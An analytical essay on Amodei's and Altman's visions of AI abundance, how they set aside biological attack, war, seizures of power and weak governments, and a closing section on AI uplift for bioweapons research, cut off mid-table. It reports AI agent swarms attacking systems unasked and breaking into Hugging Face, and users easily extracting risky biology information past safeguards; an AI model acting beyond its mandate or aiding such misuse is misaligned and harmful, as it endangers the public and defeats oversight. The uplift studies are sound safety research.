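# Misuse, war and failing governments in visions of AI abundance

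## What the visions promise and what each promise needs

An abundance vision is a public account of a future in which advanced artificial intelligence makes health, goods, energy or knowledge plentiful. Such accounts used to come mostly from futurists. Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would in effect merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Now the heads of the leading AI companies write them too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the long essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a shorter blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025.

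Both men mostly describe benefits in a world where laboratories stay open, ships sail, courts enforce contracts, and nobody who could wreck or capture the new technology does so. How much of the promised abundance would still arrive in a worse world depends on what each benefit needs, and those needs differ a good deal.

### Powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that outdoes a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, as a person working remotely can. It can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware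 used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Such a country has no body, so it depends on power stations and chip factories to exist, and on laboratories, trucks and clinics to help a sick child.

Amodei leaves open when powerful AI will arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. In a January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further off. On the shorter estimate, the promised decade would begin in 2027 or 2028.

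### The claims, and how firmly each man makes them

Amodei's central claim is that powerful AI could make as many major discoveries in biology in five to ten years as human biologists would make in fifty to a hundred. He estimates that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. It is usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, or the mRNA vaccines that became famous during the Covid pandemic. He thinks powerful AI could make at least ten of these discoveries a year instead of one.

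He bases the factor of ten on the history of the field. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as scrappy afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of a model could pursue them at once. He doesn't promise a century of progress in a single year because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. His estimate is an informed guess by someone who worked in the field, and nobody has measured how a million extra geniuses would affect biology.

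The results he derives from the compressed century include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He is more careful about poverty. He thinks five to ten years is a reasonable time for a good fraction of the health benefits, "maybe 50%", to reach even the poorest countries. His "dream scenario" for the economy is 20% annual growth across the developing world, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. That is twice the best precedent he cites, the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century.

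He reckons the scenario would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per head, growth of 20% a year gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, compared with roughly $13,000 in China. So the region would come close only after about ten years, and only if the 20% is growth per head rather than growth in total income, because its population grows by some 2.5% a year. Two years without growth would cut the ten-year figure to about $8,600.

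Altman gives fewer percentages. He expected 2026 to bring systems that find new insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the physical world. (By January 2026 Amodei was reporting that models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.) Altman wrote that intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and that with both, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the old way. Those robots then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and datacentres. As datacentre construction becomes automated, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. TechRadar highlighted his line that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is well within grasp.

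Some of these statements are forecasts, some are goals, and some hold only if something else does.

| Claim | Kind of statement | What the writer attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years (Amodei) | Forecast, offered as a guess | Powerful AI exists |
| About half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries in that time (Amodei) | Forecast | A huge effort in global health, philanthropy and politics |
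| Developing countries become healthier than rich ones are today (Amodei) | Goal | The same effort |
| 20% annual growth in the developing world (Amodei) | Goal | Will not happen by default |
| New insights from AI in 2026, working robots in 2027 (Altman) | Forecast: "likely" for the insights, "may" for the robots | Nothing |
| Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s (Altman) | Forecast, stated flatly | Nothing |
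| Almost anything else people want (Altman) | Conditional | Abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance |
| Much faster progress through robots that build robots (Altman) | Conditional | Robots can run the whole supply chain |

Amodei's entire picture also assumes that everything goes right. Even then, his confidence drops as he moves away from the laboratory. He is optimistic about bringing new medicines to poor countries, but "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth. A writer in Arena Magazine who admired the essay still asked what it would take for America, or any country, to realise the benefits on his timescale. Amodei gives only a thin answer in the essay, because he holds that most of medicine follows from the big discoveries.

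### From discovery to use: one drug

A benefit passes through five steps before it changes many lives: discovery, testing, production, delivery and the sharing of the gains. Lenacapavir, an injection that protects people against HIV for six months at a time, shows what each step requires. It is a simpler case because it was developed without powerful AI. The science is finished, but the work of producing the drug, delivering it and sharing the gains remains.

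**Discovery.** The American company Gilead Sciences developed lenacapavir, which stops HIV from copying itself inside cells, according to Radar Africa's *Landmark deal slashes lenacapavir price to $40 for 120 countries*. A company at this stage needs equipped laboratories, skilled people and investors who trust that they will own what it finds. If AI did the thinking, the company would also need advanced chips and a lot of electricity.

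**Testing.** A trial of a preventive drug has to follow healthy people until enough infections occur in a comparison group to show a difference. Even a better-designed trial has to wait for those infections. Lenacapavir succeeded in testing, and fundsforNGOs reports that it gave nearly 100% protection. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for prevention in June 2025, and the World Health Organization recommended it in July. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that drugs with large effects move faster. Regulators cleared the Covid mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he allows about a year for a drug in his forecast. Even a fast trial needs clinics that stay open, volunteers who keep returning and a regulator whose decisions other countries trust.

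**Production.** Gilead's twice-yearly HIV prevention shot has a US list price of about $28,000 a year. Two Indian manufacturers, Dr Reddy's and Hetero, are to make generic versions for 120 low- and middle-income countries at about $40 per person per year. *Deals Set $40 Generics of Twice-Yearly HIV Prevention Shot for 120 Countries* (Particle.news) describes upfront finance and promises to buy in volume from Unitaid, the Gates Foundation and other backers. Gilead also had to license its patents without royalties. fundsforNGOs reported that the first generics were expected in mid-2027, two years after the American approval. Production depends on factories, credit, contracts that hold across borders, and open trade in ingredients and finished doses.

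**Delivery.** Eswatini received the first African supplies in November 2025, five months after that approval, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* reports that by mid-2026 nine countries had received 191,620 doses, about 14% of what they planned to give that year, and nearly 66,000 people had started on the drug. It also describes problems with the rollout. Eswatini ran short and set 10,000 doses aside so that existing patients could get their next injection. In Mozambique uptake fell despite high demand, partly because clinics lacked supplies for the dried blood samples they send away to confirm that a person is free of HIV before the first shot. Kenya found that clinic hours clashed with the working hours of the people most at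 risk, and sent outreach workers to bars, brothels and truck stops. The nine countries had trained more than 10,000 health workers to give the twice-yearly injection, and delivery depends on those workers being able to get to work and on vans being able to reach the clinics.

**Sharing of the gains.** Gilead supplies the current doses at no profit, at a price it has not disclosed. The United States and the Global Fund, an international body that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, aim to reach 3 million people through 2028, as the Global Fund announced in *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026). Who gets the drug therefore depends partly on how foreign governments spend their taxpayers' money. According to fundsforNGOs, the programme gives priority to countries with strong testing and follow-up. This makes medical sense, because missing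 the second injection leaves a person unprotected, but it also means that people in countries with weaker health systems wait longer. Where no donor pays, a government needs taxes to buy the drug, and courts and auditors to keep officials from selling it.

Amodei thinks medicines generally get used once they are developed, and lenacapavir partly supports this. Rich and poor countries launched it at much the same time, which aidsmap calls rare. The main shortage in 2026 was of the drug itself, which automated factories might well relieve. They would help less with blood tests, trust and clinic hours. Lenacapavir was also a favourable case, with a nearly perfect drug, health ministries ready to use it and a foreign donor backing it.

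Other promises depend on the chain in different ways. Software needs little beyond a working phone, a network and electricity. Markets can distribute consumer goods, and Amodei points out that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without any charity. Altman's promise of cheap energy and robots depends mostly on production, since every mine, port and chip plant in his loop has to keep running for the loop to speed up. National growth requires the most, because governments have to take good economic advice and act on it for years, and Amodei concedes that corruption and weak institutions are obstacles.

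Health could therefore improve without growth. The research organisation Rethink Priorities contrasts economists who trace poverty to disease, heat and poor soils with others who trace it to rulers and elites who profit from bad institutions. New medicines and crops address disease and poor soils. If the economists who blame institutions are right, the medicines could reach half the people in the poorest countries and the 20% growth would still not happen.

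### What limits intelligence, on Amodei's account

Amodei rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when something else is scarce. Amodei wants to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five such limits.

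Physical processes limit how fast research can go. Cells divide and animals age at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to be done in sequence, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time to develop, however much thinking goes into it.

Sometimes researchers lack the data they need. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist would be in much the same position, though it might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

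In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. Amodei suspects that economies are a bit like this, which is one reason he doubts that an AI could plan one centrally.

The next constraints are human, and include laws on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, although the technology worked. The last constraints are the laws of physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires.

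Several of these limits weaken over time. Better laboratory models could replace some animal experiments, and better science could make some human trials cheaper or unnecessary. The other factors restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but it gradually makes it possible to work around them. This is why Amodei can acknowledge all five limits and still forecast a century of progress in a decade.

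None of the five factors is an adversary. A slow regulator, a frightened patient or a corrupt customs office can be an obstacle, but none is trying to burn down the laboratory or take it over, and the list leaves out people who are. This matters because more intelligence helps against a fixed obstacle, whereas an opponent with access to AI gets smarter too. Amodei writes later in the same essay that human conflict is adversarial and that AI can help both sides. He still bases his biology forecast on the five factors, so its five to ten years include time for cells to grow and officials to sign forms, but not for attacks.

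### The four dangers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power among the worries that a "country of geniuses" should raise. Four dangers do the most damage to the five steps.

An AI-assisted biological attack is the deliberate release of a disease by a person, group or state that used AI to make or spread it. It disrupts delivery most, because it sickens health workers and fills clinics. It can also halt trials, close borders to trade and lead governments to restrict the biological research that discovery depends on.

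Great-power war is direct armed conflict between the strongest states, above all the United States and China. It threatens discovery because it could disrupt the supply of chips and electricity, and production because it could disrupt factories and shipping. It would also divert money and staff from the other steps to the war effort.

In a seizure of power, a person or small group takes control of a state illegitimately, by force or from within. Laboratories and factories may keep working much as before, so the main damage is to the sharing of the gains, and to delivery wherever the new rulers reward loyalty with access to medicine or income.

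The remaining danger is a government that lacks state capacity, meaning the ability to tax, keep order, enforce law and deliver services, or one whose rulers have that capacity but don't want to use it for the public. Delivery and sharing suffer most. Testing also suffers where the regulator is weak, though other countries can discover, test and make drugs for such a country far more easily than they can staff its clinics or collect its taxes.

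## How the texts set the dangers aside

Amodei and Altman both know that powerful AI is dangerous. Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he usually writes about risks, and Altman turns to "serious challenges" near the end of *The Gentle Singularity*. When a forecast leaves out one of the four dangers, the writer has set it aside. He describes a benefit and assumes that somebody has dealt with the danger, without showing how. Amodei and Altman do this in six ways, some of which leave the reader much better informed than others.

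### Six ways to do it

Amodei sets the dangers aside mainly by describing a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right", a condition he repeats in his closing pages. The condition covers all four dangers, which is honest of him, but it is so broad that a reader can't tell which danger matters to the cancer cures, which matters to economic growth, or how likely the condition is to hold. It is also harder to meet than it seems. If each of the four dangers independently had a 2% chance of striking in any given year (an invented number, and one that people could lower), the chance of getting through ten years without any of them would be about 45%.

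He also limits his forecast about infectious disease to "natural" disease. He never mentions biological attack in the essay, and the forecast could still be true if somebody released an engineered virus. Readers who miss the word "natural" could think he is predicting an end to all epidemics.

Altman puts his main political assumption, "(and good governance)", in a parenthesis. He explains how intelligence gets cheap but not how governments get good. He calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress, but his own assumption implies that governance is a third. For example, officials who steal a health ministry's drug budget also limit progress, and cheap electricity won't stop them.

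Altman also suggests that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he defines as making sure that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They would then "focus on making superintelligence cheap, widely available" and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. But AI is already widely distributed before the first step is complete. Altman writes in the same post that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day. Alignment in his sense might well stop a model from helping a terrorist, since hardly anyone wants terrorism. It is less clear what it would mean in a war between two large countries whose people want opposite things. Wide distribution guards against concentrated power, but it also puts the technology within reach of more people who might misuse it.

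Amodei uses a similar order in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He supposes that developers have kept AI under control before he turns to misuse, and that the security problems have been solved before he turns to jobs. This does little harm, because he discusses each danger before he assumes it away. Bauschard (2026), in the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, objected to what looked like a worse case in Amodei's later writing on China. On Bauschard's reading, Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, then assumes that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. This is partly unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they kept it.

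The fourth way is to leave the dangers for a separate essay. Amodei wrote about the hopes in 2024 and most of the dangers in January 2026, when he described the civilisation in his earlier essay as one "where the risks had been addressed". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the two as a pair, with upsides in one and dangers in the other. Readers had to wait fifteen months for the second essay. A bigger weakness is that Amodei describes a world where everything goes right and then a set of disasters, but leaves out the outcomes in between. He doesn't estimate in either essay how many of the cures would still reach people after an attack that killed a million people but didn't destroy civilisation.

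Altman trusts people to cope with whatever goes wrong. "Society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", he writes. He expects some things to go really wrong and people to learn from them. His evidence is that workers found new jobs after the industrial revolution and that users got used to astonishing chatbots within a few years. These are fair examples of adaptation, but the mistakes in both were small enough to survive and visible enough to correct. The argument works best for harms like scams, where people get many attempts at a defence. It is weaker for a contagious disease, which can spread faster than institutions learn, and for a ruler who has just seized power, who may close the newspapers and courts through which a society finds out about its mistakes.

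Altman went further in October 2026, when a Politico interviewer asked him how OpenAI's view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He replied, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening", for the sake of the benefits and of people's agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He would turn down a bargain that guaranteed no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good than bad with the technology. He would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

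Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, reports that Altman described an alternative in which a single San Francisco laboratory keeps the technology, makes sure nothing bad happens and doles out the benefits. He called that trade completely unacceptable. So he would accept more misuse by many people in return for less control by a few.

This is the most candid of the six ways, since Altman admits that people will get hurt. Weighing good uses against bad ones makes sense for fraud, where each case does limited harm and the total over a million cases is fairly predictable, but not for a danger whose worst case outweighs everything else combined. Altman concedes this by leaving catastrophe out of the trade-off. The weak point is that somebody then has to decide where to draw the line between bounded and catastrophic harm.

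TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic would therefore also let some harmful models through, so its position is probably closer to OpenAI's than Altman suggested. A major biological attack or a great-power war would easily exceed this threshold. A seizure of power might not, because a small group could take over a government with fewer than 50 casualties and hardly any damage to property. The threshold is also hard to apply to a government that slowly stops running its clinics, because there is no single event to measure.

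### What they discuss openly

Both men address politics to some extent. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei devotes one of his five main sections to peace and governance, and it is the gloomiest in the essay. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will structurally advance democracy and peace. He recalls that people at the start of the twentieth century thought war was over for good, and that American policymakers expected free trade to liberalise China. He thinks AI could give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance, and that liberal democracy may not even be likely to triumph. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI.

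Amodei treats peace as one more benefit of AI, but the other benefits also depend on it. He opens his discussion of peace by supposing that everything in the sections on health, the mind and poverty has gone well, and then asks what could still make people suffer. He therefore presents war as a threat to a world that is already rich and healthy. But a war could just as easily start in year three, with the trials half finished and the chip factories half built, before most of that health and wealth existed.

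The table shows how each man treats the four dangers in his essays from 2024 to 2026. "Silent" means he doesn't mention the danger.

| Text | Biological attack | Great-power war | Seizure of power | Failing governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Silent; the forecast covers only "natural" disease | AI can help both sides; democracies should take the lead | Stronger autocracies; silent on coups | Corruption and weak institutions; AI might improve public services |
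| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Silent, beyond a general reference to safety issues | Silent | Superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country | Assumes good governance |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | A full section | Conquest by a country far ahead in AI; doubts about nuclear deterrence | A full section, which covers democracies and AI companies as well as China | In passing |
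| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | One of four risks that compulsory tests should cover | A coalition of democracies that defend one another | By governments or by companies | Slow legislatures and drug regulators |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Names bioterrorism in a list of risks | A Chinese lead could bring military domination | AI in the hands of authoritarian powers | Companies need government support to coordinate lawfully |
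| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026 | A misuse that depends on developers' safeguards | Authoritarian states must not build AI first | The same worry about authoritarian states | Outlines a law for governments to pass |

Amodei didn't discuss biological attack in 2024, but he gave it a full section fifteen months later. Over the same period, he paid less attention to failing governments in poor countries. In 2024 he worried about corruption that keeps poor countries poor. By 2026 he was worried mostly about rich countries' governments acting too slowly. He barely discussed countries that can't pay their nurses, though much of the promised health gain would have to occur there.

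### How Amodei returned to the dangers

Amodei's January 2026 essay has separate sections on biological attack and the seizure of power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his line "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and his awkward admission that, after authoritarian governments, he worries most about AI companies. He treats war as part of the seizure of power, because he fears that a country far ahead in AI could conquer others and that nuclear weapons might no longer deter it. He says little about weak governments. He notes that some democracies are losing their safeguards and that American policymakers have rejected even simple rules for AI, but he doesn't return to the corruption and weak institutions he discussed in his earlier essay.

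He added the dangers but kept the benefits, and he stated two of them more broadly. The compressed century, which in 2024 covered biology and medicine, had become one of "scientific and economic progress" in January 2026. He had described 20% growth as a dream scenario for the developing world. He now suggests that 10–20% a year may be possible, and no longer says that he means poor countries. The bottom of that range is more cautious than the original figure. But if the claim now covers rich countries as well, it is bolder, because rich economies hardly ever sustain growth of even 10%.

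In the same essay he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop the technology, or even slow it substantially, to deal with the dangers first. He argued that if one company stopped, others would carry on, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought a slight slowdown was possible, because export controls on chips could hold the autocracies back by a few years and the democracies could use that lead to build more carefully.

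By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was writing mainly about governments that cannot keep up with AI. Congress can take several years to act, and he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. He called for mandatory testing of the most capable models, limits on what governments and companies may do with AI, and a coalition of democracies, so all four dangers appear in some form. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this approach as Cold War logic, in which the state is both protector and possible tyrant.

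A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulator, and in the June essay Amodei warns that AI will "simply jam or overload" the system unless it changes. His 2024 forecast allowed about one year per drug. At seven and a half years, only drugs that entered the pipeline in the first two and a half years could win approval within a decade, and none could within five years. He expects highly effective drugs to move faster and he proposes reforms, so the forecast could still come true. But he did not adjust it, even though he had now named particular institutions that would have to change first.

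In September Amodei reversed his position on speed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents using OpenAI's models attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

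His plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

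Amodei still thinks the people who called for a pause in 2023 were wrong, because they could not have used the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, and he compares studying their faults to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be worth having now, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. His position has changed less since January than the new slogan suggests. As Bauschard explains, Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. He had already proposed using some of that lead in January, and would now use more of it.

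The September essay begins with the benefits, which he states at least as strongly as he did in 2024. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", and he seems to count those years from now rather than from the arrival of powerful AI, as he did in 2024. He adds that AI could bring a renaissance of democracy and freedom. He expressed the same hope in 2024, but only after several pages on how hard it would be to achieve.

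If slowing down delays critical AI capability by a year or two, the cures will presumably come about a year or two later as well, and some patients will miss them. Amodei has personal reasons to feel this, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The five to ten years in his opening paragraph do not appear to allow for the delay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei still opposed a pause because he didn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that builders and governments can change the odds, so he asked how to build AI as well as whether to. He wrote that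 he had understood early in his career that the benefits would be at least as incredible as he had imagined.

Over two years, Amodei grew more worried but promised no less. In January he thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively. By September he thought the whole industry had to slow down to keep them good, and he still put the cures five to ten years away. One defence is that his forecasts always had a condition attached, and a new reason to doubt the condition doesn't change what would follow if it held. But a patient with cancer wants to know what to expect, and that depends as much on whether the condition is met as on the forecast.

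### Why set a danger aside at all

Writers have sound reasons to describe the benefits of AI without the dangers. Nobody can properly cover virology, nuclear deterrence, coups and public finance in one essay, and Amodei suggests that experts in biology, economics, international relations and other fields should write a better version of his together. Every forecast also leaves something out, and readers don't expect an engineer who predicts a bridge's traffic to discuss the chance of an invasion.

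Amodei describes a good future mainly because he thinks people need a goal. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough", he writes, and he wants something that could make people rise above their squabbles. A picture of success also shows how much people would lose in a disaster. A finance minister deciding what to spend on defences against biological attack ought to know what an attack would destroy, and if cures for most cancers are a few years off, that loss is much larger than it looks today.

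He also explains that he had focused on risks and written little about benefits because people's choices can greatly change the risks. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, "unless the risks derail everything". That is a reasonable way to divide his time, but the argument about markets applies less well to medicine for people who can't pay, as the donors and guaranteed orders behind lenacapavir show.

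### When it misleads

Political philosophers have argued for decades over a similar practice. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles would govern a society in which everyone does their part and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He called this ideal theory and thought people needed it before they could think systematically about real injustice. Charles Mills replied in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005) that philosophers who begin this way rarely go on to address injustice. Mills accepted that every theory simplifies, and he drew on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between leaving out a feature of the world and assuming a feature it lacks.

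Amodei's word "natural" narrows his claim about disease by leaving something out, without adding anything false. Altman's "good governance" is closer to what Mills objected to, because it attributes to governments a quality that many of them lack. Mills also complained that theorists don't return to what they left out. That applies only partly to Amodei, who did return to the dangers but hasn't yet reconsidered the benefits in light of them.

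Mills also thought such omissions tend to suit people who are already well placed, which is a worry when the heads of AI companies write about the future of AI. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that companies praising AI's benefits can sound like propagandists. Self-interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to check the assumptions.

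Leaving a danger out of a forecast about AI doesn't bias the forecast if the danger would be just as large without AI. A great earthquake could ruin a decade of medical progress, for example, but it is equally likely either way. Biological attack does depend on AI. Amodei's medical forecast needs an AI that can direct nearly everything biologists do, and he later fears that same ability in the hands of somebody who wants to release a plague, so a forecast that includes only the cures is one-sided. The same is true of the seizure of power, since millions of capable copies that follow orders are as useful to a plotter as to a hospital. War is a mixed case. The United States and China could fight over Taiwan without AI, but a race for a decisive lead gives them a new reason to. Failing governments depend least on AI of the four, because most of them were failing already.

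Writers about air travel can leave out mid-air collisions because air traffic controllers are already dealing with them, but AI had much less oversight of this kind by late 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in October that Congress had not passed a law on the technology, although the companies had just agreed to voluntary standards at the White House and OpenAI was backing a California law that makes them publish safety plans. Amodei mentions two other steps, a hotline with China for reporting incidents and the arrival of the first outside evaluators at Anthropic. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals for a federal law met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, as it largely does for now. Company leaders ask the government for rules, and the federal government has mostly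 settled for promises from the companies, so a reader who assumes that one of them is dealing with the danger may find it relying on the other.

The amount by which a forecast overstates the expected benefit depends on how likely its assumption is to fail and how much of the benefit would then be lost. If the promised benefit is B, the smaller benefit that arrives if the assumption fails is b, and the chance that the assumption holds is p, then the expected benefit is pB + (1 − p)b. The promise overstates this by (1 − p)(B − b). An unlikely danger that would eliminate the whole benefit can therefore cause a larger overstatement than a fairly likely one that would leave most of it intact.

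The dream scenario for sub-Saharan Africa puts income at about $12,400 a head after ten years. If there is a one-in-four chance of a crisis that erases two years of growth and leaves the figure at $8,600, expected income is about $11,450, and ignoring the crisis isn't very misleading. If the crisis instead erases the whole decade of growth and leaves people on their present $2,000, expected income falls to $9,800. Even that average understates the danger, because nobody would receive it. People would have a three-in-four chance of the full $12,400 and a one-in-four chance of no gain at all.

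The answers can conflict for the same danger. AI didn't create weak governments, so leaving them out doesn't bias a comparison of the world with and without AI in AI's favour. Leaving them out can still make a growth forecast badly wrong, because a badly governed country might see little of the extra growth. A single-dose vaccine depends far less on the state, and much of its benefit would remain under a bad government. All three answers count against leaving out biological attack, because AI makes it easier, companies guard against it partly by choice, and a serious attack would fill the clinics that the promised cures depend on.

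## Biological attack with AI help

Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have ever had both. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill strangers at random seldom have the discipline to finish the training. Amodei suspects that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. If so, the years of study required have unintentionally protected everyone else.

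Amodei admits exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of them used a disease that passes from person to person, and Amodei thinks even they could not have made or obtained one.

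Amodei worries more about the coaching a model can give than about the facts it can provide. Over weeks or months, a model could guide a person of average ability through a complicated process and help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. A disturbed loner would then have a virologist's abilities without ten years of training.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more likely someone is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than without it. Uplift is a ratio, so its importance depends on the success rate without AI. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds without AI and AI triples that rate, 97 in 100 still fail, but 3 cause disasters instead of 1.

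### Novices in a laboratory and novices at a desk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a working laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous answers switched off. Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

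Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But AI helped people start tasks, get further through them and grow living cells about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered success, to 2.62.

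In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they tested people on desk-based tasks. Ten novices without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who knew some programming, mostly did one long computer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting risky information from the models, even though the safeguards were on.

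One test in that study, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about specialised laboratory problems, often with an image, and requires picking every correct statement from a list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the leading model when the test came out scored 43.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. (Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions. Fable, for the public, has strict safeguards on biology, and Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones.) Two slightly older Anthropic models scored 55% and 59%, so the test no longer separates the newest models.

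Developers have also run their own trials, most of them small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them, and *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, describes a later one.

| Trial | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people, laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
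| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people, half with AI, laboratory work | The AI group did better, but there were too few people to be sure |
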